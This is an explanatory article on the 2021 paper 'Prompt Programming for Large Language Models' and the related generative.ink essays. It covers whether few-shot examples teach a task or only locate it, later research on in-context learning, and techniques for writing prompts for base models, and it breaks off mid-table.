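# "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" and the generative.ink essays on prompting

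## What are the paper and the essays, and who took them up?

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell (2021), is a short paper about controlling a language model through its input text. A set of essays on the website generative.ink accompanies it. Reynolds and McDonell's central claim is that a few solved examples of a task often point GPT-3 to a task it already learned in training, rather than teach it the task. Most of the advice in the paper and the essays follows from that claim. If the model already has the skill, the person writing the input has to find words that get the model to use it.

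### Base models and prompts

A language model computes how likely each possible token, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a text. To generate writing, one draws a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, after training it only to predict the next token in hundreds of gigabytes of text from books, articles and the internet. Researchers now call such a model a base model, to distinguish it from chat assistants, which developers train further to follow instructions. A base model continues the text it is given. Given the words "Translate French to English" and a French sentence, GPT-3 would sometimes add another French sentence instead of translating, because a longer French passage is also a plausible continuation.

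A prompt is the text a user gives the model. The meaning of the word was not yet settled in 2020. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that OpenAI's researchers used "prompt" only for the item to be processed, such as the word "llama", and called the instruction before it the "task description". Later writers use "prompt" for the whole input. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples of the task, and a few-shot prompt contains a small number of them, so "10-shot" means ten examples.

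### The conclusion in the GPT-3 paper's title

Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that job. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether GPT-3 could do tasks without changing any of its 175 billion weights. The prompt instead contained an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as the model could take in at once, typically 10 to 100.

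Scores generally rose with the number of examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot condition, which equalled or beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation, the scores were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores also tended to widen as models grew. Brown and colleagues tentatively suggested that larger models are better at what they called meta-learning, in which a model learns broad skills and pattern recognition during training, then uses them within a single prompt to adapt to the task. They called this second stage in-context learning, because the model improves by using what is in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

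Scores that climb like this have two possible explanations. The model may be learning from the examples a mapping from inputs to outputs that it did not have before, which is task learning. Or it may already have had the mapping, and the examples make clear which task the writer wants and what form the answer should take, which Reynolds and McDonell call task location. For some tasks, task learning is hard to believe. As Reynolds and McDonell note, a few pairs of sentences cannot contain the vocabulary and grammar of French, so nearly all the French that GPT-3 uses in translating must come from its training.

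Reynolds and McDonell object to the title of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper because the phrase "few-shot learners" suggests that the model learns a task from the examples in its prompt. They argue against this as "the common interpretation" of few-shot prompting, but claim only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning the task from the examples. The paper itself is more cautious than its title. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say their terms are meant to be agnostic about whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. They also concede that the zero-shot condition can be "unfairly hard", since someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know what the table should look like, however much they knew about sprinting. Reynolds and McDonell explain the poor zero-shot scores in much the same way.

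The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Brown and colleagues had some evidence of real learning, because they included tasks that were unlikely to be in the training data, such as using an invented word after seeing it defined once. Task location explains results on those tasks less well than it explains translation. Reynolds and McDonell dispute how much of the gain on ordinary benchmarks comes from learning, and whether a low zero-shot score shows that a model lacks an ability. Their evidence was a French-to-English test in which a prompt with no examples beat their own re-run of OpenAI's ten-example format. They tested only that task because their budget and time were limited.

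### From the paper to the essays

Reynolds and McDonell posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2021. The seven-page paper then appeared in the extended abstracts of CHI 2021, the main academic conference on human–computer interaction. The venue suits the paper because Reynolds and McDonell describe the work as exploratory and look forward to a time when anyone fluent in a natural language can be a programmer.

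The first half of the paper contains the argument about examples and the translation test. The second half covers prompt programming, the authors' term for designing a prompt so that the desired output is its likely continuation. Two ideas in this half have a long later history. One is serializing reasoning, or having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which most people now know as chain-of-thought. The other is the metaprompt, a general phrase or template that is combined with a question to make the model write its own prompt for that question.

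The essay "Methods of prompt programming" on generative.ink began as an adaptation of this second half and grew to cover more. Much of the new material is about what goes wrong, including the different ways that examples can mislead a model as well as guide it. For instance, when the essay's author tried to generate fake Google results from a few real ones, GPT-3 put a Wikipedia page at the top even for searches that no Wikipedia title would match. The essay also describes how to tell a bad prompt from a task the model can't do, by tracking the probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer as the prompt changes. A rise shows that the change helped, even if the model still gets the answer wrong nearly every time.

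The essay also discusses open-ended work at length, including fiction, lists of ideas, and simulated places and people. The paper is mostly about tasks with a right answer and covers little of this work, though the essay's author thought it the best use of a model like GPT-3. The essay also reports failures more openly than the paper. It marks which sample outputs reached the right answer, and many did not. In November 2021 the author added a correction noting that a piece of GPT-3's algebra that had looked fine was wrong, and that nobody had pointed out the error for months.

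Two companion essays report their own experiments. "List sorting does not play well with few-shot" reports that GPT-3 sorted lists less accurately when examples followed the task description. "Amplifying GPT-3 on closed-ended questions" tests prompts that make the model reason before it chooses among fixed answers.

### The people they built on

Reynolds and McDonell did not claim to have invented prompt programming. They wrote that little about it had reached the academic literature and that most of what people knew was on blogs and social media, among users of OpenAI's paid interface and of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They named four people in particular.

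Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, had been experimenting with GPT-3 since June 2020, and Reynolds and McDonell call his survey of its abilities the most comprehensive. He had it write poems, parodies and dialogues, and clean up text copied from PDFs. Much of their outlook also came from him. He described prompting as a new kind of programming, and advised people to imagine that a human had already written the text they wanted and to ask how it would begin. To get a plain summary of a passage, for example, one might write that a second grader had asked what it meant. He also insisted that a failed prompt shows only that the prompt failed, since another might succeed. This is logically correct and a useful corrective to benchmark scores from a single badly worded prompt, but the rule is lopsided, because under it no number of failures counts as proof that a model cannot do something.

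In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti (2020) tested how much wording matters by keeping a story's title and invented author fixed and changing only the line above them. The first version introduced "an award winning short story", the second just a short story, the third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the fourth said that the story came from fanfiction.net. He published five stories for each version without picking the best, leaving out only four outputs that were not stories. The prose got worse in the order he had predicted, and the fanfiction versions had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced which story, so the results illustrate more than measure how a base model matches the quality of writing that its prompt implies, even when that quality is poor.

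The other two had worked on reasoning. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Zachary Robertson (2020) used a question-and-answer dialogue in AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to propose a procedure for adding up a list, corrected its mistakes, and then had it carry out the procedure. One copy of the model split off the first number, and another kept the running total. Given the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the two copies reached 21, after Robertson twice asked again because the output was not an answer. GPT-3 was less reliable with larger numbers. It added 278 and 56 correctly but gave 1241 as the sum of 115 and 23.

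A commenter on Robertson's post worried that the most impressive demonstrations to circulate will tend to be those where it is hardest to see how much of the work the human did in setting up the context. That worry applies to all evidence of this kind. The commenter thought only a little of this was going on in Robertson's case, though Robertson said that finding the right prompts was not trivial and that he had nearly given up several times.

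The Twitter user KaryoKleptid had posted similar dialogues, also made in AI Dungeon, in which GPT-3 broke mathematical problems into steps and checked candidate answers one after another. Branwen's reading list, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, dates these posts to 17 July 2020. It also includes anonymous posts from the same year on the message board 4chan, whose users had discovered the technique by posing problems to fictional characters, including a wolf goddess from a Japanese novel series. Reynolds and McDonell do not mention the 4chan posts, and say that their survey is not exhaustive. Reisner wrote about the 4chan users' discovery in The Atlantic in April 2026, under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

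### Reception

The paper, a seven-page extended abstract, has been widely taken up. Surveys cite it partly for its terminology. *The Prompt Report* traces the term "prompt engineering" to a 2021 paper by Radford and colleagues and, slightly later, to Reynolds and McDonell, who use it alongside their own "prompt programming". It adds that several earlier papers had done prompt engineering without using the name, so Reynolds and McDonell are credited with helping to establish the term. Their own phrase has also survived, though it is less widely used. The timeline in *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) lists "prompt programming" next to chain-of-thought among the developments from 2020 onwards.

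Tutorials used more of the content but made it slightly less precise. *A Complete Introduction to Prompt Engineering For Large Language Models* (2022) attributes to Reynolds and McDonell the claim that few-shot learning is "actually a misnomer", omitting their qualifier "often". It then draws five principles from the paper but leaves out metaprompts. One principle recommends constraining the output with phrasing such as "Translate this French sentence to English", or with quotation marks around the French. The paper treats these as half-measures that still leave room for the wrong continuation, and recommends a stricter layout. Other readers took the paper to mean that prompts without examples are always better. The methods essay directly addresses this reading, explaining that some tasks, such as those that need an unusual output format, are easiest to convey by example, as the paper had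 also said.

Branwen in turn added the translation result to his writing on GPT-3 as evidence that OpenAI had underestimated its model, and admitted that the result surprised him. His site also hosts a copy of the methods essay.

Some readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, admired the essays enough to make a bound book of them. They argue that the essays are still worth reading because developers build every chat assistant on top of a base model, so understanding base models remains useful. They also concede that good prompting was not enough to make base models commercially valuable, and that this took further training on human feedback.

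Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was drawn to the fiction on generative.ink. His essay, read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), is about GPT-3 stories whose characters come to suspect that some kind of fiction engine is writing them. He passes on the explanation that this tends to start with a mistake, such as a mobile phone in a Victorian story. GPT-3 then has to predict how a text supposedly written by a person would continue, and a dream or a simulation is one of the few things that would explain the phone.

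## Do examples in a prompt teach a task or only identify it?

Reynolds and McDonell argue that examples mainly show GPT-3 which task to do and what layout to follow. If so, a prompt that makes both clear without examples should work as well as one with ten. They tested this prediction in their French-to-English experiment.

### The translation test

Reynolds and McDonell scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches a human translation of the same text. For each length n from one to four words, BLEU takes the precision pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the output that also appear in the human version. It then combines the four:

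BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP is a penalty for output shorter than the human translation, and otherwise equals 1. The counts cover the whole test set, so a score of 33 doesn't mean the model got a third of the sentences right. A good translation that uses different words from the human one loses points, and a sentence the model leaves in French earns almost none.

The experiment tested three prompt formats on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. One copied OpenAI's format. The "simple colon" prompt put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the line below it. The "master translator" prompt followed the French phrase with a statement that a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

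| Prompt format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, re-run | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's, re-run | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's, re-run | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored 33.3, well above the 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for OpenAI's ten examples. The master translator prompt scored higher than OpenAI's ten examples on both models.

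These comparisons change both the layout and the number of examples, but the table also shows the effect of each separately. In OpenAI's format, going from no examples to ten added 9.2 points on both models. In the colon format, it added 0.6 on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. So examples helped a lot when the layout left the task unclear, and hardly at all when it made the task clear. Task location predicts this pattern. If the models were learning to translate from the examples, the examples should have helped in both formats. This seems to be better evidence for the paper's claim than the zero-shot win on Curie, which partly reflects the poor layout of the ten-example prompt.

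The evidence is still thin. OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples for the two models that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Babbage and Curie. Both scores are higher than any in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell couldn't re-run the test with that many examples because of limits on OpenAI's interface. With one example, their re-run scored 9.8 points below OpenAI's result on Babbage and 7.3 below on Curie. Both gaps are larger than the colon prompt's 5.4-point lead on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the interface had changed or that OpenAI had used settings they didn't know about. They may also have matched the wrong models. They inferred that Babbage had 6.7 billion parameters and Curie 13 billion, whereas *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. That would explain some of the shortfall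 but not all of it, because OpenAI's 6.7-billion model scored 31.6 with one example and Curie scored only 24.1.

Without error bars, differences of a point or less mean little. The 14.6-point gap between the two zero-shot formats on Curie is much harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that the prompt can cause a low zero-shot score. One language pair isn't enough to show that this happens "often". Reynolds and McDonell also say that simple reformatting improved most of GPT-3's worst zero-shot results, especially in question answering, but they give no scores.

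"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" also proposes a sharper test but doesn't carry it out. Many failures with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt were "catastrophic", meaning the model never attempted a translation. It wrote more French, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. The paper predicts that with these cases removed, the scores with no examples and with 64 would be similar or even equal, while the score with one example would be significantly worse than both. If examples taught translation, much of the gap between no examples and 64 should remain. A fair test would have to drop the same sentences from every condition, since the model might fail to attempt the harder ones more often.

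### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

Later in 2021, Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical account that closely resembles task location. The model behaves as if some hidden "concept", such as the conventions of a short biography, had produced the text so far. It weighs up the possible concepts and predicts accordingly. Written as a sum over tasks, as in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), the formula is:

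p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The probability of an output depends on how likely it would be if the task were certain, and on how likely each task is given the prompt. Examples can improve the result just by making the intended task more likely, without making the model any better at it.

Identifying a task can look a lot like learning it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bare prompt leaves a 0.4 probability that the text calls for translation and 0.6 that it calls for something else, such as more French. Suppose also that each example is five times as likely to appear if the task is translation. Each example then multiplies the odds of translation by five, so the probability of translation rises to 0.77 after one example and 0.94 after two. If the model gets 80% of sentences right when it translates, and none otherwise, its accuracy rises from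 32% to 62% to 75%, even though its ability to translate French hasn't changed. A zero-shot prompt that made translation 94% likely would give the same 75%.

Real prompts are messier because a list of examples doesn't read like ordinary text. After saying Einstein was German, a biography would normally go on to his occupation, but a prompt might move on to Gandhi's nationality. Each join between examples therefore gives the model some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the predictions still become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, provided that the information inside each example outweighs the confusion at the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more information per join.

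They tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text generated from five known concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples made no difference. Examples also didn't help when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, as one would expect if a model can only use examples to identify concepts it has already learned.

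The simulations also reproduced some of GPT-3's odder behaviour. In some settings, a few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level, and more examples brought it back up. The colon prompt on Curie shows the same pattern, scoring 33.3 with no examples, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural structure of the prompt causes the initial drop. Reordering the same four examples could also change accuracy by 10 to 40%.

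This evidence is limited because Xie and colleagues built the training text to have the structure their theory requires. They also note that a model trained on much of the internet may have general skills, such as copying or reordering, that combine into tasks it has never seen.

For real models, it is hard to know which tasks were in the training data. One indirect method is to compare a model's scores on datasets released before and after its training data was collected. *Task Contamination* reports that, after controlling for difficulty, GPT-3 models and several open models do better on the earlier datasets. This fits task location, but another possible explanation is that the models saw the test questions with their answers, in which case high scores don't show that they have the skill.

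### How examples can do harm

When Reynolds and McDonell looked at why a single example hurt the colon prompt, they found that GPT-3 was reading the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuous story. Content from the example then leaked into the translation. They call this semantic contamination. The methods essay on generative.ink describes three more problems, which often overlap with it:

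- **Overfitting:** the model picks up a pattern that the examples happen to share but the task doesn't require, as with the fake Google results that always began with Wikipedia.
- **Distraction:** the model could work out the task better from a description, but the examples lead it to rely on them instead.
- **Contextual baggage:** the presence of examples suggests a test or a study guide, so the output becomes as generic as the sentences in such material.

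The essay's author advises using more examples, and more varied ones, to reduce contamination and overfitting. Stating in the prompt that the examples are independent of one another can also help. Contamination can be useful when the examples are deliberately chosen so that their content bears on the question.

Better models don't seem to be immune to contamination from examples. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) placed five culturally loaded numbers in a prompt as examples before an unrelated request. The numbers measurably shifted the output, but only in sufficiently capable models. A model must have learned a number's associations before they can affect its output.

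The evidence for distraction came from the companion essay on list sorting, in which GPT-3's accuracy fell steadily as more examples followed the task description. Fabien Roger later repeated the test with ten-item lists on davinci-002, another OpenAI base model. It sorted about 60% of the lists correctly with no examples and about 25% with 32, so examples again reduced accuracy. But a more elaborate zero-shot prompt, which framed the task in Python, also scored about 60%, no better than a plain one. Roger concluded that the essay's result mostly didn't replicate. On the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a newer open model, he found no meaningful differences between the prompts. He guesses that beyond a certain size, models do simple tasks like this about as well as they can whatever the prompt. Distraction may therefore be a weakness of particular models more than a general effect of using examples.

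### What happens when the labels are wrong

Another way to test what a model takes from its examples is to randomize their answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this with 16 examples of a classification or multiple-choice task, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". They tested six language models, each with two methods of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases and usually stayed well above the zero-shot level, whereas a model that learned the task from such examples should do very badly.

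Other changes reduced accuracy more. It fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere. With the more usual scoring method, it fell by 5 to 16 points when they replaced the labels with random English words. Showing only inputs or only labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. The models evidently relied on the examples for the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the format. Min and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell and say their results are consistent with task location.

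In a footnote, they disagree with Reynolds and McDonell on one point. They attribute to the pair the view that examples are unnecessary, and reply that examples are the easiest and least ambiguous way to prompt a model. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" and the methods essay recommend examples for some tasks, and the essay adds that they are unlikely to become obsolete any time soon.

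The random-label result has limits of its own. The average hides some large effects, including a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences. Most of the models were also fairly small. Pan and colleagues therefore varied the size of the model and the number of examples, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models. They compared three kinds of label:

- **Correct labels**, which allow the model both to recognise the task and to learn from the pairs.
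- **Random labels**, which leave it only the chance to recognise the task.
- **Arbitrary symbols**, such as 0 and 1, which consistently stand for the correct labels. Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols for every prompt and removed any description of the task, so the model had to get the mapping from the examples.

With random labels, even the smallest models did better than chance, but accuracy barely changed with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with the correct words. Small models thus seem able to recognize a task from examples, while the ability to learn one seems to appear with scale. This matters for the translation test because Babbage and Curie are among the smaller models, where one would expect task location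 to explain most of what examples do.

Still, the large models may have learned little. They could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and only had to learn that 1 meant good. Pan and colleagues concede that the model may be mapping the new symbols back to concepts from its training, and say one could regard this as an advanced form of task recognition.

Reversing the labels is a harder test, because the examples contradict what the model knows. Krishna Kumar (2025) did this in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* with eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 90.4% right with no examples. With eight reversed examples, it gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the reversed label 52.6%. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. The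 main statistic behind this conclusion is the share of answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is zero by definition.

The other figures support a less absolute conclusion. Eight examples raised the share of reversed answers from about 10% to more than half, though the model was still far from adopting the new rule. Earlier work by Wei and colleagues, which Krishna Kumar summarises, found that models as large as GPT-3 can eventually follow reversed labels. A Bayesian explanation could be that reversed sentiment is an unlikely task at first, so it takes many examples to make it the most likely one. But Krishna Kumar also cites findings that in-context learning breaks the consistency rules of Bayesian inference, and that no number of examples fully removes the influence of training. The formula is probably best treated as an approximation of what these models do.

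### Recognition and learning inside the model

Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for the two processes inside models in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025). They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and looked for "recognition" heads, which push the model towards the set of possible labels, and "learning" heads, which favour the correct label over the others. Then they switched off the top 3% of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, the model still mostly gave valid labels, but accuracy dropped by about 30%.

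They also recorded the output of the recognition heads on prompts with examples, then added it to the model's internal state on prompts without examples. This raised zero-shot accuracy to about the level reached with examples. The result comes close to directly demonstrating Reynolds and McDonell's explanation for poor zero-shot scores, at least in classification, where much depends on knowing the permitted answers. The learning heads helped more when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. Translation is also free-form writing, so the classification result may not carry over to it. And a head that favours the correct label may be drawing on knowledge from training, so the method doesn't fully justify the name "learning".

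### The case of Roish

One example in the methods essay is hard to explain as task location. To show what examples are good for, the essay uses an invented language called Roish. The prompt gives one English sentence, "Writing about language models is fun", with its translation, "Writingro aboutro languagero modelsro isro funro". It then asks for the Roish version of "The weather is lovely!" Roish was invented for the essay, so GPT-3 can't have learned it in training, and the translated sentence is the prompt's only clue to the rule. By Pan and colleagues' definition, producing the right answer would be task learning. The essay gives no output, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 could do it.

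An experiment by Frieda Rong provides similar evidence. Rong gave GPT-3 a deliberately unnatural task, labeling sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and it did so almost perfectly. The pairing of inputs and labels did matter in this task, and Min and colleagues mention Rong's work as a possible exception to their findings.

The model needed the ending "ro" to do the task and got it from the prompt. A defender of task location could reply that GPT-3 already knew how to add an ending to every word, from Pig Latin and similar games, and that the example only supplied the ending. That may well be how the model does it, but if "locating" a task can include filling in details like this, almost any success with a new rule will count as location, and it becomes hard to say what result would be evidence against the claim.

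## How does one write a prompt as a program for a base model?

A prompt programmer has to find text that gets the model to do the task. Reynolds and McDonell start from the fact that GPT-3 learned to approximate how human-written text continues. The programmer therefore works backwards, as Branwen advised, from the wanted output to the text that would come before it.

Reynolds and McDonell call their approach to writing prompts anthropomorphic. Predicting how a passage continues requires guessing what its writer knew and intended, which people practice all their lives. They rely on this practice because they think an exact theory of prompting would be about as hard to write down as the physics of observable reality.

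Reynolds and McDonell warn against treating GPT-3 as one person, and compare it to "a superposition of authors". A person who reads an ambiguous request usually settles on one meaning. GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any writer might have continued the text, so two outputs from the same prompt can seem to come from people who disagree about what the text is. For example, a request for explanations that are thorough and simple and that point out the user's mistakes could open a helpful conversation, or a comic one in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. Janus, who wrote the methods essay on generative.ink, later developed this view into an account of language models as simulators, which separates the model from the characters whose words it produces.

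### Three ways to specify a task

The simplest way is to name the task. Reynolds and McDonell call the name a signifier, a term from the study of signs. It can be a word such as "translate", or a layout, such as the labels "French:" and "English:". A signifier doesn't explain how to do the task, so it works only if the model can already do it. But it is compact, since "translate French to English" covers every French sentence. Signifiers also combine. The methods essay gives the example of a comment in Python code for a function that returns "the sum of the even numbers" in a list. "The even numbers" supplies the input for "the sum of", much as one function in a program passes its result to another.

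Demonstration means giving solved examples. On this account, they work because human writing is full of lists that repeat one operation on different items, so another instance is the likely continuation. Reynolds and McDonell recommend examples when a task has an unusual format or when its rule is easier to show than to describe.

Some intentions are hard to name and would take paragraphs to demonstrate. For these, Reynolds and McDonell suggest a "memetic proxy", a figure or situation so familiar that mentioning it conveys the intention. One can write a prompt that puts a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand to get a certain kind of answer, or write a conversation between a teacher and a student to get thorough, simple explanations that correct mistakes. Because so much existing writing follows the teacher-student pattern, the model is less likely to turn the conversation into comedy.

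Whether a prompt names a task or specifies it by proxy depends partly on the prompt writer's purpose. Branwen had GPT-3 rewrite a passage in the style of Tolkien. This names the task if the goal is Tolkien's own style, but Tolkien is a proxy if the goal is high fantasy in general.

Reynolds and McDonell didn't measure how well proxies work. Their closest test was the master translator prompt, which invokes an expert. It beat the plain labels on Babbage but not on Curie.

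### Ruling out the wrong continuation

A prompt can fit the continuation you want and still fail because it fits others equally well. Reynolds and McDonell show this with the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed on the same line by a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". They then revise the prompt step by step.

| Version | What the change makes less likely | What can still happen |
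|---|---|---|
| Instruction and sentence on one line | | The model adds another French sentence, the most common failure |
| New line after the French | More French directly after the sentence | The French text runs over several lines |
| "Translate this French sentence to English" | A second sentence, because the instruction mentions only one | The writer worded the instruction loosely and more French follows |
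| Quotation marks around the French | More French after the closing mark | The French is a dialogue with several quoted parts |
| Labels "French:" and "English:", with the output starting after "English:" | Any French at all | The model translates badly |

The last version is the simple colon prompt from the translation test. Reynolds and McDonell give no scores for the versions in between, so the ranking is based on their experience. The labels also don't mark where the answer ends. A base model may finish the translation, write "French:" on a new line and generate another sentence, so the software running it has to cut the text off at that new line.

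A long list of examples can also be seen as a way to rule out unwanted continuations. After many translated pairs, almost any continuation other than another pair is implausible.

### Debugging a prompt

GPT-3 often got stuck repeating itself. According to the methods essay, at least one of three causes was nearly always present: a short prompt, a prompt unlike anything in the training data, or a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

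One proposed explanation is that a model repeats itself when the probability of new text is spread across many possible continuations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeating the last line has a probability of 0.10 and thirty new continuations have 0.03 each. Something new is nine times as likely as a repeat, but temperature zero selects the repeat because it is the single most likely continuation. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely. The author presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

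The remedy is to write a fuller, more natural prompt. To get titles for surreal paintings, the author first had GPT-3 continue a story about a hall of paintings, then switched to a bare list after getting a few varied titles to put in it.

Other failures come from tokenization, which splits text into tokens rather than separate letters or digits. A long number may split in unpredictable places. Branwen found that GPT-3 solved anagrams better with spaces between the letters. He also reported Matt Brockman's finding that writing numbers with commas improved arithmetic several-fold. Commas break a number into groups of one to three digits, which are far more common in the training data than long numbers. People also tend to use commas when they write out sums, which may help too.

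When the right answer is known, one can measure a prompt without waiting for a success. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so programmers usually add up the logarithms:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Suppose a new layout raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.02. Ten samples would contain no right answer 99% of the time with the old prompt and 82% of the time with the new one, so someone reading them would probably not notice that the right answer had become twenty times as likely. The method only works if the interface reveals token probabilities and the answer has a fixed wording. For a translation, the probability of one correct version can fall because another correct version has become more likely.

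A prompt can also fail because the model doesn't attempt the task, so failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. If a prompt gets a model to attempt a translation only 5% of the time, a model that can translate 80% of sentences correctly will score 4%. That is the same score as a model that can translate only 4% of sentences but has a prompt that always gets it to attempt the translation.

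Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task. This is feasible for translation, where an extra French sentence is easy to spot, but much harder for multiple-choice questions, where a wrong letter looks the same whether or not the model attempted the task.

One developer interviewed for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave up after 30 versions of a prompt and concluded that "the model is trash". Thirty failures don't prove the model is bad, but they are decent evidence if the prompts really differed and each made the task clear.

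### Writing by selection

Fiction and lists of ideas have no correct answer, so the methods essay's author relies on human judgment. The writer generates several continuations, keeps the best one, fixes any mistakes and generates again from there. Choosing and correcting matter because everything the model produces becomes part of its next prompt. In the author's experience, nonsense in the prompt harms later output more than a brilliant line improves it, so text generated without these checks gets worse as it gets longer.

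To estimate roughly how much selection can help, suppose each new passage has a one-in-five chance of derailing the story. Without selection, 11% of stories would survive ten passages. If the writer picks from three independent candidates each time and can recognise a bad one, 92% would survive. The author suggests choosing the best of three every few sentences, which fits Branwen's estimate that about one GPT-3 output in three to five was good with a well-tuned prompt.

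Lists of ideas work the same way. The writer adds the best new items to the list, which gives the model better examples for the next round. The author built a writing program called loom to keep several versions of a story going at once. A good page of fiction written this way may contain dozens of human choices, so the results are hard to use as evidence about GPT-3 alone.

### How far is a prompt a program?

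Liang and colleagues count a prompt as a program if it accepts variable inputs and runs inside other software. This includes a prompt that turns any meeting transcript into a list of tasks, but not a one-off question to a chatbot. As in ordinary programming, the 20 developers they interviewed split large jobs into smaller prompts, chained them, saved old versions, and tested the parts separately and together.

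The analogy failed when the developers had to debug a prompt. They could not step through it to find the faulty line, and several resorted to random changes. Adding requirements could make a model stop following earlier ones. Two changes that worked well separately could combine into "a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons", and one team had to rewrite many prompts after a minor update to the model. *Prompt engineering*, on Google's developer site web.dev, calls a prompt "a structured contract" between an application and a model, which seems too strong because a model may not follow all of its instructions. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but think the ambiguity of natural language will remain.

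Prompts have no agreed set of basic operations, unlike programming languages, whose definitions fix what each instruction does. In *Imprompt*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) try to supply some of this structure with a language in which the programmer describes a task using ordinary conditions and loops. A compiler then turns the description into prompts. One compiler produces a single long prompt, while the other, called stepwise, makes a series of small requests and stores the intermediate results outside the model. The programmer can also declare that an answer must be, say, true or false, and the software then blocks every token that would break the format. This makes some unwanted continuations impossible, whereas Reynolds and McDonell could only make them unlikely. The restriction applies only to the answer's form, so the model can still answer "true" when the correct answer is "false".

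Wu and colleagues tested three small models on 276 yes-or-no questions about US tax law. The stepwise compiler beat plain-language prompts on all three by 2 to 10 points, but its best score was 59.4%, and random guessing would score about 50%. In a second test, which involved adding formatting tags to text, the same stepwise program scored 94.4% on Phi-3.5 Mini and 27.8% on the larger Gemma 2 9B, which scored 77.8% with a plain-language prompt. The second test had only 18 cases, but gaps this large make it hard to say what the program means without specifying the model that runs it.

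Making the prompt look like code doesn't reliably help either. *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary text prompts with prompts laid out as Python on 12 tasks. The models continued the code without running it. Two of the three models were base models, davinci (the original GPT-3) and code-davinci-002 (whose training included both text and code). The third, text-davinci-002, was code-davinci-002 further trained on human demonstrations of following instructions. Each cell below gives the score with a text prompt, then with a code prompt.

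| Task | davinci | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
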